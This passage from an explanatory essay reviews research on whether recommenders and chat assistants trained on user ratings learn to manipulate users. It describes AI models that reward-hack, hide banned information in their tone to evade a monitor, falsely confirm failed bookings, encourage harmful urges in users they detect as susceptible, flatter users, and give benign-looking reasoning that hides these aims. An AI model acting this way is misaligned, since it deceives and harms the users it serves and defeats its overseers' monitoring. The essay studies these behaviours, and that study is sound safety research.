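The learner may have earned little extra reward by manipulating users. A simple policy that recommended at random for ten steps, then stuck with the source that had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more concerning, because the algorithm kept converging on the manipulative strategy when a less manipulative one was nearly as good. But the comparison is imperfect. About a third of the simple policy's random recommendations came from the opposing side, which unintentionally polarized its users to some extent.

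Krueger and colleagues' simulated users became more interested in whatever topic they saw, while Kasirzadeh and Evans's did almost the opposite. In both simulations, the learners exploited whatever response the researchers had built in, so the results are good evidence about learning algorithms but very little about people. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their environment as highly abstracted and say it adds less to understanding how tampering would look in a real system.

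### Short-sighted training on long-term numbers

Given these results, a developer might want to shorten the horizon and accept some clickbait. But the length of a system's horizon is not always clear. Krueger and colleagues showed that an outer loop can bring long-term incentives back, and Carroll and colleagues describe a simpler way this can happen that requires no competition between learners.

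In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, apparently without planning ahead, but its objective was the watch time of the whole session. A system like this learns to predict how much a user will watch after each possible recommendation, and shows the video with the highest prediction. The company then collects data while this version is running and uses them to retrain the predictor. Those data reflect what this version recommends later in the session, so each round of predictions accounts better for later recommendations.

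Under ideal conditions, with accurate predictions and a stable environment, this cycle converges on the same policy as reinforcement learning with the longer horizon. The researchers therefore suggest treating the longest period covered by the system's metrics as its effective horizon. If the app in the earlier example predicted satisfied sessions over the next ten visits, it could learn to push quizzes while appearing to choose one item at a time. Real recommenders meet these conditions only roughly, because predictions are noisy, tastes drift, and sites often reorder results to add variety. When the paper appeared, nobody had measured how much these departures weaken the effect.

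### An overseer who does the looking ahead

A one-step horizon prevents a system from learning slow manipulation, but also from learning anything else that takes time to produce results, such as teaching someone to enjoy string quartets. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to keep some of the long-term benefits. It targets reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, especially hacks that take several steps to set up.

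In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent chooses an action for its immediate reward plus the rewards expected later. MONA drops the later rewards and scores action *a* in state *s* as *r*<sup>I</sup>(*s*, *a*) + *r*<sup>A</sup>(*s*, *a*), where *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and *r*<sup>A</sup> is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in future. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's results.

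For the news app, the immediate scores in the first session are 0.6 for news and 0.3 for quiz clips. The app can choose quiz clips only if the overseer rates their future benefit at least 0.3 higher than that of news. An overseer might well rate string quartets that highly. The app's own later gains from the new taste don't count. The researchers prove more generally that a MONA system has no incentive to control future states or rewards, while an ordinary system has an incentive to control all of them.

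In one test of MONA on language models, a model summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to convey nationality through its tone, for instance by describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A model trained with MONA on the same rewards did about as well as a model could without using nationality.

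The protection failed when approval depended on outcomes instead of the overseer's judgement of the summary. Nationality reappeared in the summaries when approval was based on the result of letting a frozen copy of the model decide the loan.

MONA also has drawbacks. An overseer won't approve a brilliant plan if its merits only become clear later. The researchers do not recommend the method for current systems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also notes the loss of performance, but judges that myopic training significantly reduces the scope for this kind of failure. It adds that a very powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's approval.

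### Could users be the overseers?

Users already approve or disapprove of an assistant's answers, but their return visits and month-end ratings could not replace the overseer's approval, because both depend on what the assistant's earlier actions led to. A rating given right after an answer is a closer substitute, provided that training applies it only to that answer.

Even then, the assistant could earn approval by flattering the user, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot fix this. In their proof, the system still has an incentive to sway whoever gives the approval if it can do so in a single step. Developers can limit the damage by making the steps small, because a user can judge one answer more reliably than a month of coaching.

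Users may also be poor at predicting an answer's consequences. *RLHS* (2025) argues that when a shopping chatbot learns from customers' immediate satisfaction, training can reward it for manipulating what they expect from a product. The paper proposes showing evaluators a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's needs, before they give feedback. Farquhar and colleagues object that judging by outcomes can reintroduce multi-step reward hacking.

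Whether long-term feedback is better than immediate feedback probably depends on whether the user's preferences stay the same. A customer who wanted a quiet dishwasher can judge the purchase better after hearing it run. But if the user's preferences change as part of the outcome, judging in hindsight is worse. Bob, for example, judges conspiracy content much more favourably after his conversion than before it.

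Myopic training removes the incentive to start a preference change but not the incentive to reinforce one that has already happened, because the system is optimized for the user's approval at the time. A one-step system would never push conspiracy content at the original Bob, because he scores it at −100. But if a friend converted him, the system would push it at every step from then on, because the converted Bob scores it at +100.

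To avoid this, developers could get approval from people the assistant has not influenced, or ask users at the start which changes they would welcome. But outside overseers know less about the user, and early answers go out of date as users change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Developers would also have to keep long-term results from shaping the assistant indirectly, through retraining or the choice between versions. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) notes that approval alone can be gamed if the agent can plan over many steps to influence it, as an assistant that optimizes its users' ratings over months can.

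## Have deployed recommender systems changed what people want?

People debating deployed recommender systems often conflate three claims: that feeds influence what people want, that this influence raises the platform's score, and that a system learned to influence people because doing so raised its score.

Researchers can show that a recommender influences preferences by giving randomly chosen people a different feed and measuring their preferences afterwards. To show that this influence benefits the platform, they also have to show that users whose preferences changed earn it more than users whose preferences stayed the same would from the same feed. To show that the recommender learned to influence users because of that benefit, they have to vary its training, for example by comparing a recommender rewarded for later gains with one that is not. There is now decent evidence of influence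 and a little evidence that it can benefit the platform. Nobody has shown that a deployed recommender learned to influence users for that reason.

### Displayed ratings pull people's own ratings

Some of the clearest evidence of influence comes from laboratory experiments. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues had people watch the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rate it out of five stars. Some first saw a made-up prediction of their rating. Those who saw a prediction of 4.5 stars gave the episode 3.48 on average, those who saw 1.5 gave it 2.78, and those who saw no prediction gave it 3.22.

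People's ratings also shifted toward the predictions when a real recommender made them and the researchers raised or lowered them by 1.5 stars. In a third experiment, with jokes, each star added to or subtracted from the prediction moved people's ratings by about 0.35 stars. The effect depended on trust in the system. When the researchers described the recommender as an early test version, the gap between ratings given after high and low predictions shrank to a quarter of a star, too small to distinguish from chance.

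The prediction influenced people's ratings about as much when they saw it after the episode as before it. By then it was too late to change how much they had enjoyed watching, so the prediction probably changed the rating they gave and not their taste for sitcoms. This makes the results less alarming than the paper's title.

A changed rating can still raise a system's score, because developers often judge recommenders by how closely their predictions match users' ratings. Suppose the joke recommender displays a prediction 1.5 stars too high. The user's rating rises by about half a star, so the measured error falls from 1.5 stars to about 1. The system looks about a third more accurate, but it has learned nothing about the user. The distorted rating then becomes training data, which makes later recommendations worse, according to *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems*.

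### Feeds and political attitudes

The largest field experiments concern politics. Opinions about politics differ somewhat from tastes in videos, but surveys routinely measure these opinions, and Russell's warning was about political extremes.

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. But their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly over three months. Other experiments run with Meta limited reshared posts or showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, describe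 the effects of these experiments on political attitudes as robustly null.

These experiments removed the algorithm for people who had already been using it. If it had already changed them in a lasting way, removing it would not reveal the change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) therefore tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. In the summer of 2023, they asked 4,965 active US users of X which feed they normally used, then paid them to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks.

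Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, as at Meta. But switching it on for people who had been using the chronological feed raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither group changed its party allegiance or its feelings about the two parties.

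The researchers attribute the asymmetry to a change in whom people followed. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some began to follow those accounts. A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so the influence can outlast the algorithm. The researchers found that the switchers' chronological feeds would now contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

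The result is based on only about 1,200 of the participants, those who had started on the chronological feed. That feed is not X's default, and people who choose it may react unusually to losing it. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. The study covered one platform in one summer, and an algorithm that promoted conservative posts.

Researchers have also changed people's attitudes with their own rankings. They usually measure affective polarization, how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other, on a 100-degree scale. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. Ranking posts that expressed partisan animosity or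 antidemocratic attitudes higher raised affective polarization, and ranking them lower reduced it by about 2.1 degrees.

Stray and colleagues ran a longer test of five alternative rankings across Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people over six months. One ranking favoured posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another added news from a politically varied set of reliable outlets. Taken together, the five rankings narrowed the gap in warmth by about 1.5 degrees. That is about two and a half years of growth at the average rate of the past few decades, 0.6 degrees a year. But the effect on the researchers' broader index of polarization was only 0.027 standard deviations, and most of the ten preregistered outcomes did not move. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the usual feeds, which probably made the effects smaller.

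I would not put much weight on the exact effect sizes, but the null results from Meta no longer support the general conclusion that ranking has no effect on political attitudes.

It is much less clear whether the platforms benefited from the shift in attitudes. X's algorithm raised engagement and changed opinions, but the change in opinions may not have caused the rise in engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, and more of them came from entertainment accounts, so people may have stayed longer because the posts were more fun. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, polarization fell while daily use rose by 0.32 minutes on X and fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit. This gives little support to the idea that polarized users are always worth more to a platform, although the new rankings also changed what people saw, which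 could have affected their use directly.

### Why click logs can't settle the question

Field experiments are slow and expensive, while platforms already have years of click records. But those records can look the same whether a user's tastes changed or the recommender got better at learning them.

Suppose a user of the news app clicks 30% of the quiz clips it shows in January and 60% in June. Perhaps the user always clicked 60% of word quizzes and no celebrity quizzes, and the app showed equal numbers of both in January but had learned to show only word quizzes by June. Or perhaps the user came to like both kinds more, and went from clicking 30% of each to clicking 60%.

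Labels for the two kinds of quiz would help, but no set of labels covers everything a person might respond to, such as the presenter's voice. A more reliable check is to show January's mix again in June. Clicks will fall back to 30% if the app has only learned the user's taste, and stay at 60% if the taste has changed.

If a user comes to like quizzes, the app may not be responsible, since the user's friends might all have taken them up at the same time. An analysis of the film-rating site MovieLens found that the range of films recommended to users, and the range they engaged with, narrowed over time, but people's interests might narrow with experience on any site. Statistical models don't remove the difficulty, because preferences are never in the data. Carroll and colleagues infer them from clicks by assuming a rule for how people choose given what they like, and a different rule would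 produce a different history of preferences from the same clicks.

### How Google measured what its ads taught people

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), advertising researchers at Google, solved much of this problem with an experiment, described in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. They tested whether the ads on search pages change how readily people click on ads in general. One group of users got altered ads, typically for about three months, while another group got the usual ones. The researchers then showed both groups identical ads and measured the remaining difference in clicking. The same check would work for A/B tests of assistants.

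The drawback is that researchers learn the result only at the end. To track the change as it happened, they also showed the altered ads to a new group each day, drawn from people who normally saw the usual ads. The long-term group saw the altered ads on the same day, but only that group had been seeing them over time.

People's readiness to click on ads changed gradually and then levelled off. The curves roughly followed *L*(1 − *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>), where *t* is time, *L* is the eventual change and *r* is a learning rate that was about the same for all ten system changes plotted. The full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), attributes the change to the relevance of the ads people had seen or clicked and the quality of the pages they linked to. People learned to click on ads if the earlier ones had been good and to ignore them if not.

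This is the best evidence that influence on users can affect a deployed system's score. Google acted on it by changing its ad-ranking formula in 2011 to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad. It later halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years, which benefited the business. As with clickbait, considering long-term effects favoured treating users better.

People, not the system, discovered this. They ran the experiments, modeled how users would react and wrote the result into the objective. The users' preferences probably did not change, either. Someone who has clicked on several useless ads may want a cheap flight as much as ever but expect less from the next ad.

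Platforms can study longer periods by keeping a holdout group of users who receive none of the changes that the company tests on everybody else. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes how Facebook's holdout allowed the effects of ads to be studied over years. Comparing the holdout with other users shows the cumulative effect of many small changes, which separate tests of a few weeks would miss, and accounts for shifts in taste that would have happened anyway.

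A holdout experiment can't show what people would want with no recommender at all. People in the holdout also have friends outside it, who pass on what their own feeds have shown them. Unless researchers finish by giving both groups the same feed, as Google did, a difference in clicks may reflect better matching rather than a change in what people want.

### Narrowing without a long-term objective

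*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) showed that a recommender can narrow its users' tastes while choosing items based only on their current interests. So even a good experiment that found such narrowing wouldn't show that the system had learned to cause it.

In one simulation, a recommender repeatedly picks five items from a pool of 100. The user's interest in an item determines the chance of a click, which is 50% at an interest of 0, 73% at 1 and 88% at 2. For items that reinforce interest, each click raises the user's interest slightly, and each showing without a click lowers it by the same amount. With a step of 0.01, interest rises by an average of about 0.0046 per showing for an item at 1, and about 0.0076 for an item at 2. The more the user likes one of these items, the faster their interest in it grows and the more often the recommender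 shows it.

In one simulation, a recommender was given the user's exact interests and always showed the five items that interested the user most. It did not account for later steps, yet the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to a handful of items. Two standard algorithms that estimated the interests from clicks produced the same narrowing. Even random recommendations changed the user's interests, though much more slowly.

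The result depends on how interest responds to exposure. In a simpler version of the model, interest in an item that the system keeps showing follows μ<sub>*t*+1</sub> = (1 + *k*)μ<sub>*t*</sub> + *b*. If *k* is positive, interest generally keeps moving towards an extreme. If *k* is between −2 and 0, as it might be for someone who tires of repetition, interest settles at −*b*/*k*. With *k* = −0.1 and *b* = 0.2, it settles at 2 however long the system keeps showing the item. People probably respond in both ways, depending on the item.

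Jiang and colleagues found that a steady supply of new items, combined with continuing random exploration, did most to prevent the narrowing. A little randomness could worsen the narrowing by helping the recommender find the items whose appeal grew fastest.

Another of their recommenders ignored current interest and chose the items that could increase it most. This maximized clicks in the long run and changed the user's interests by far the fastest. The comparison suggests that a real recommender that had learned to steer its users should change them more than a short-sighted one does, or in a more profitable direction.

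### What would show that a system had learned to steer

None of the field experiments described here made that comparison. They changed the ranking that people saw but didn't test why a platform's own system ranks posts as it does. X's algorithm might promote conservative activists because their posts attract replies, because of choices the company made, or because users they convert come back more often. Only the last would be learned steering, and Gauthier and colleagues' data can't distinguish it from the other two. They note that an earlier study found that the platform's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company.

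A platform could test the claim by training two recommenders on the same data, one rewarded for clicks in later sessions and the other only for the next click. It would randomly assign users to one or the other for several months, then show everyone the same feed. Ordinary feedback loops would affect both groups, so if the first recommender's users had changed more and now clicked more on the shared feed, the reward for later clicks would be the likely reason. The platform would still need to check that the first recommender hadn't simply earned more trust by avoiding clickbait.

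The lack of such a result is weak evidence that steering doesn't happen, because few people outside the companies could run the test. The small effects in the field experiments suggest that a recommender would have trouble learning to steer from any one person's clicks. But a large platform learns from hundreds of millions of people at once, and averaging over them can reveal effects too small to see in one user.

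## Do chat assistants trained on user ratings learn to influence the people who rate them?

Outsiders can download a small chat model, train it on whatever feedback they like and read its answers, but they can't retrain YouTube's recommender. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat models on feedback from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The models learned to encourage addictions, lie about failed bookings and agree with extreme political views, because those answers earned better ratings. Most of this is flattery or deception, and it is harder to tell whether an assistant trained on ratings also learns to change what people want.

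### Training on simulated thumbs

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained Meta model that is small by the standards of 2026. In each round, the model answered a batch of users played by a second language model, which also rated the answers from 1 to 10. Real users mostly leave a thumbs up or down, if anything, so the researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model to answer more like the thumbs-up conversations and less like the thumbs-down ones, then ran another round with the new version. A company could run the same loop by retraining its assistant on the ratings that arrive after each release.

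Another language model wrote about 128,000 opening prompts for 28 sub-environments, such as gambling or hotel reservations, in four settings.

| Setting | Opening prompts | What tends to earn a high rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | Support for a harmful urge | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | 12,800 | Not hearing that the booking failed | To hide the failure, or cast doubt on the trip |
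| Advice on actions | 25,600 | A good experience after trying something risky | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | 12,800 | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards is thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy more cards. The trained model calls the plan clever and explains how to keep colleagues from noticing. In the booking setting, the tool always returns an error that only the assistant can see, so a user who is told that the flight is booked has no immediate reason to doubt it.

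Before training, the model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful answers appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

### Singling out two users in a hundred

At first, every simulated user could be led to reward bad answers. That is plausible for booking, where users can't see the error, but not for therapy conversations, where many people would rate honest advice more highly. The researchers therefore split the therapy users into a susceptible group, who rewarded encouragement, and a second group, who rewarded good advice. Background notes described the susceptible users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

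Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A model can earn higher ratings from a harmful answer if it can tell which users are susceptible to it. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and the answer raises their ratings by three points and lowers everyone else's by three (the point values are invented). Giving the answer to everybody changes the average rating by 0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 3, a loss of 2.88 points. Giving it only to the susceptible users raises the average by 0.06. A company watching average ratings would hardly notice that rise, and a tester posing as an ordinary user would not see the harmful answer.

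The model could identify susceptible users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up experiment, the only clue to which half of the users were susceptible was their favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned to use this clue even faster. In another version, both groups had identical opening prompts, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It ended up behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

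### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into every round of training. In therapy conversations, this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could mislead a developer who relied on them. Even without the added safety examples, those tests were poor at detecting the behaviour. Training on ratings often barely changed the scores for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores no longer differed from the original model's.

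The other remedy used a stronger model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, yet the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones it missed. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to question whether users really wanted to make the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York, which a filter is less likely to flag than a false confirmation.

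When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor looking for openly malicious plans would have found few.

### Which of these behaviours changes a preference?

The therapy users already want to gamble or drink, and the political users already hold their opinions. The model gets its rating by endorsing those desires and opinions, and each of these conversations ends after one answer, so it doesn't need to change them. A false booking confirmation changes what the user believes but not how much they want the flight.

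If the assistant instead talks the user out of the trip, the user no longer wants to go and has no failed booking to complain about. The assistant has slightly changed what the user wants because the original preference was inconvenient to satisfy.

The advice setting comes closest to the preference shifts in earlier sections. For example, a user who has never gambled asks whether to try online bingo to relax. After the assistant answers, another model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and a random draw weighted by that estimate decides whether they do. Users who go ahead have a good time, which can raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The training score averages both turns, so the first answer gets credit for a rating that depends on what the user did afterwards. As with Bob and the conspiracy content, the system gains from an experience it helped bring about.

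Even here, the simulation records only that the user tried bingo and enjoyed it, not whether they want to play next week. The researchers wrote the enjoyment into the setting, which they call unrealistic. They named the behaviour "feedback gaming" because they thought the established term, "tampering", suited deeper and more lasting changes, such as those to preferences or values.

All these results come from conversations of one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, which should strengthen any incentive to steer people slowly, and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour. But training became unstable, and they concluded that their method wasn't a good enough optimizer for longer conversations. The experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether a longer horizon makes steering worse.

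### Were the users realistic?

No real people took part in the experiment. A small language model simulated most of the users and followed instructions about what to reward, so the result may only show that a model can learn whatever behavior those instructions favor.

The researchers accept that some settings are unrealistic but argue that the 2% result makes this matter less, since their argument needs only a small minority of real people who would reward bad answers. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to convince real evaluators that wrong answers were right. They think paid evaluators should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about them and can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general.

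The reply addresses how common susceptible people are, but not how often they leave feedback. The simulated users rated every answer, whereas users of Meta's chat assistant give a heart to about one answer in a thousand. If 2% of users are susceptible and react as often as everyone else, a million answers would get about 1,000 hearts, about 20 of them from susceptible users. A large service would still collect many such signals, but a model would need more data to learn the pattern than it did in the simulation.

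### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

A related problem appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

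The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI was already training its models on several rewards at once, covering qualities such as correctness and safety. Its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company wrote that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so had probably amplified the shift.

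That account is rightly hedged, because the update also included fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI said that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, and that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Its post gives no results for a version trained without the thumbs reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from that reward.

The events of the release are better established. OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests might have caught the problem, but they relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval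 could do well on both the tests and the reward.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from earlier the same week, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead. As with clickbait, that should help with flattery that people tire of, but not with influence they come to like.

### What happens when companies train on real reactions

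Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a cleaner experiment from Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a model to predict which answers from Meta's assistant would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They built three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to the heart reward (0, 0.1 or 0.3) and compared them on at least a million real prompts each.

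The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with the weight at 0.1 and by 28% with the weight at 0.3. Hearts are rare, so the larger gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. The models' tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one.

The model with the highest weight also began to include goodbyes in its answers for no reason. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The share of answers containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes produced several goodbyes in a row. Both heart-trained versions produced about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

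This is good evidence that training on real reactions can produce behaviour nobody asked for. But the goodbye habit isn't a form of influence, and a model that keeps ending conversations is hardly making people depend on it. The trial did not measure whether people's wants or beliefs changed. Users give hearts to single answers, but Meta chose hearts as a reward partly because people who gave a larger share of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. So a company may choose a reward for its link to long-term use even when training scores one answer at a time.

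In the companion app Chai, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies and a separate model picked the one most likely to keep the user engaged. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports that this lengthened conversations by up to 70%, even though Chai didn't retrain the chatbot with reinforcement learning.

In a month-long test, choosing replies that would keep the user talking lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised 30-day retention by 12.1%. Choosing replies that the user wouldn't ask the bot to rewrite raised retention more, by 24.7%, but lengthened conversations by only 3.6%. Avoiding bad replies may simply make a better product, and these figures don't suggest that users' tastes had changed. Williams and colleagues note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous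 things involved platforms that optimize for user feedback, including Chai. They think the training could have contributed, but they have no direct evidence.

Some newer methods learn from users' messages and don't need a rating button. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, use people's follow-up messages to revise unsatisfactory answers, and also train on a reward that accounts for each user's long-term history. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains on raw conversations without ratings, and adapts to simulated users as they keep talking. Both report better instruction-following. A follow-up such as "that's not what I asked" gives the model more information than a thumbs up. But people can only correct the mistakes they notice, and a user who believes a false booking confirmation may thank the assistant instead of correcting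 it.

### How people rate influence at the time

Training on ratings would favour influence only if people rate it well. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant Claude for any that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their value judgements or take over decisions that ought to reflect their values. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

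They then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where users appeared to have acted against their own values. These users often showed regret, a sign that they had noticed the harm.

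This comparison can't show that the distortion caused the high ratings. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who share a grand theory about themselves may give high ratings whatever the assistant says.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard preference model, which is used to score answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, and used the model to pick the best. Picking from more answers barely changed the share of picks that were disempowering. That is a better result than raw user ratings would suggest, and it fits OpenAI's account that its main reward signal had limited sycophancy until other changes weakened that signal.

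A randomized experiment gives stronger evidence that influence and approval go together. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one willing to disagree. Afterward, those who used the sycophantic chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports that these participants rated the chatbot's answers about 9% higher.

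This comes close to preference change in real people, since willingness to make up with someone depends partly on what a person wants. But the researchers made the chatbot sycophantic themselves, so the experiment shows what ratings would reward, not what a model learned from them. They also measured intentions right after the chat, and some participants may still have apologized later.

### And how they rate it later

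Later ratings can expose deception that earlier ones miss. *RLHS*, which proposes showing evaluators simulated outcomes, also reports a study in which 200 people used shopping chatbots to look for products that met set requirements, such as an 8K screen. One chatbot was trained on simulated customers' immediate satisfaction and the other on their satisfaction after seeing an outcome.

| | Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
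|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Trained with simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

*RLHS* reports that people rated the two chatbots equally well before learning whether the product met their requirements. Only the second rating, given after they found out, showed that one chatbot had misled its customers.

An assistant's manner can also become less appealing over time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared models that sought a personal relationship with users to models that avoided one. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking models more engaging by 11 percentage points, but those models became less appealing over a month of use. A relationship-seeking model would therefore get less reward for its warmth from ratings collected at the end of the month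 than from ratings collected on the first day.

The shoppers' requirements stayed the same, but there is some evidence that conversations with an AI can change what people want. In the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI afterwards, including those who had wanted a human. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI. Their preferences for whom to talk to about personal matters shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

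No model was trained on these people's ratings, and some of them may simply have found AI better at this than they expected. Still, a company could profit from this shift. An assistant scored on return visits would score higher for every user who came to prefer it to a friend, and asking those users a month later whether they were satisfied might raise its score further.

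## What changes when the assistant remembers the user?

The models that Williams and colleagues trained could learn about a simulated user only from the current conversation and any background notes supplied with it. Commercial assistants now write such notes themselves and keep them for years.

### From conversation to profile

An assistant's memory is a set of facts about the user that it keeps between sessions and uses to shape later answers. A language model retains nothing from a conversation once it ends, so the software around the model picks out facts from what the user says and stores them as text. When a new conversation starts, the software places some or all of these facts in the system prompt, which is text the model processes before the user's first message.

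Companies handle these steps differently. OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, explains that ChatGPT at first saved a fact only when given a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. Now a background process goes through past chats and keeps revising a summary of the user. Depending on the plan and region, memory can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Claude saves facts under separate topics during the chat. By default it leaves out health, religious beliefs and politics, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

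Remembering a user doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the user deletes a stored fact, later answers no longer depend on it. Training on feedback does change the weights, usually for all users, and leaves no entry that a user could read or delete. The same information can end up in both the memory and the weights, because OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if a user has left that setting on.

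An assistant that remembers a preference doesn't always act on it. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences, checking separately whether each system could recall a preference and whether it took the preference into account. The best system acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it could recall. In the paper's main example, an assistant learns of a user's peanut allergy while polishing an email and later recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

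### Memory is an input, not a reward

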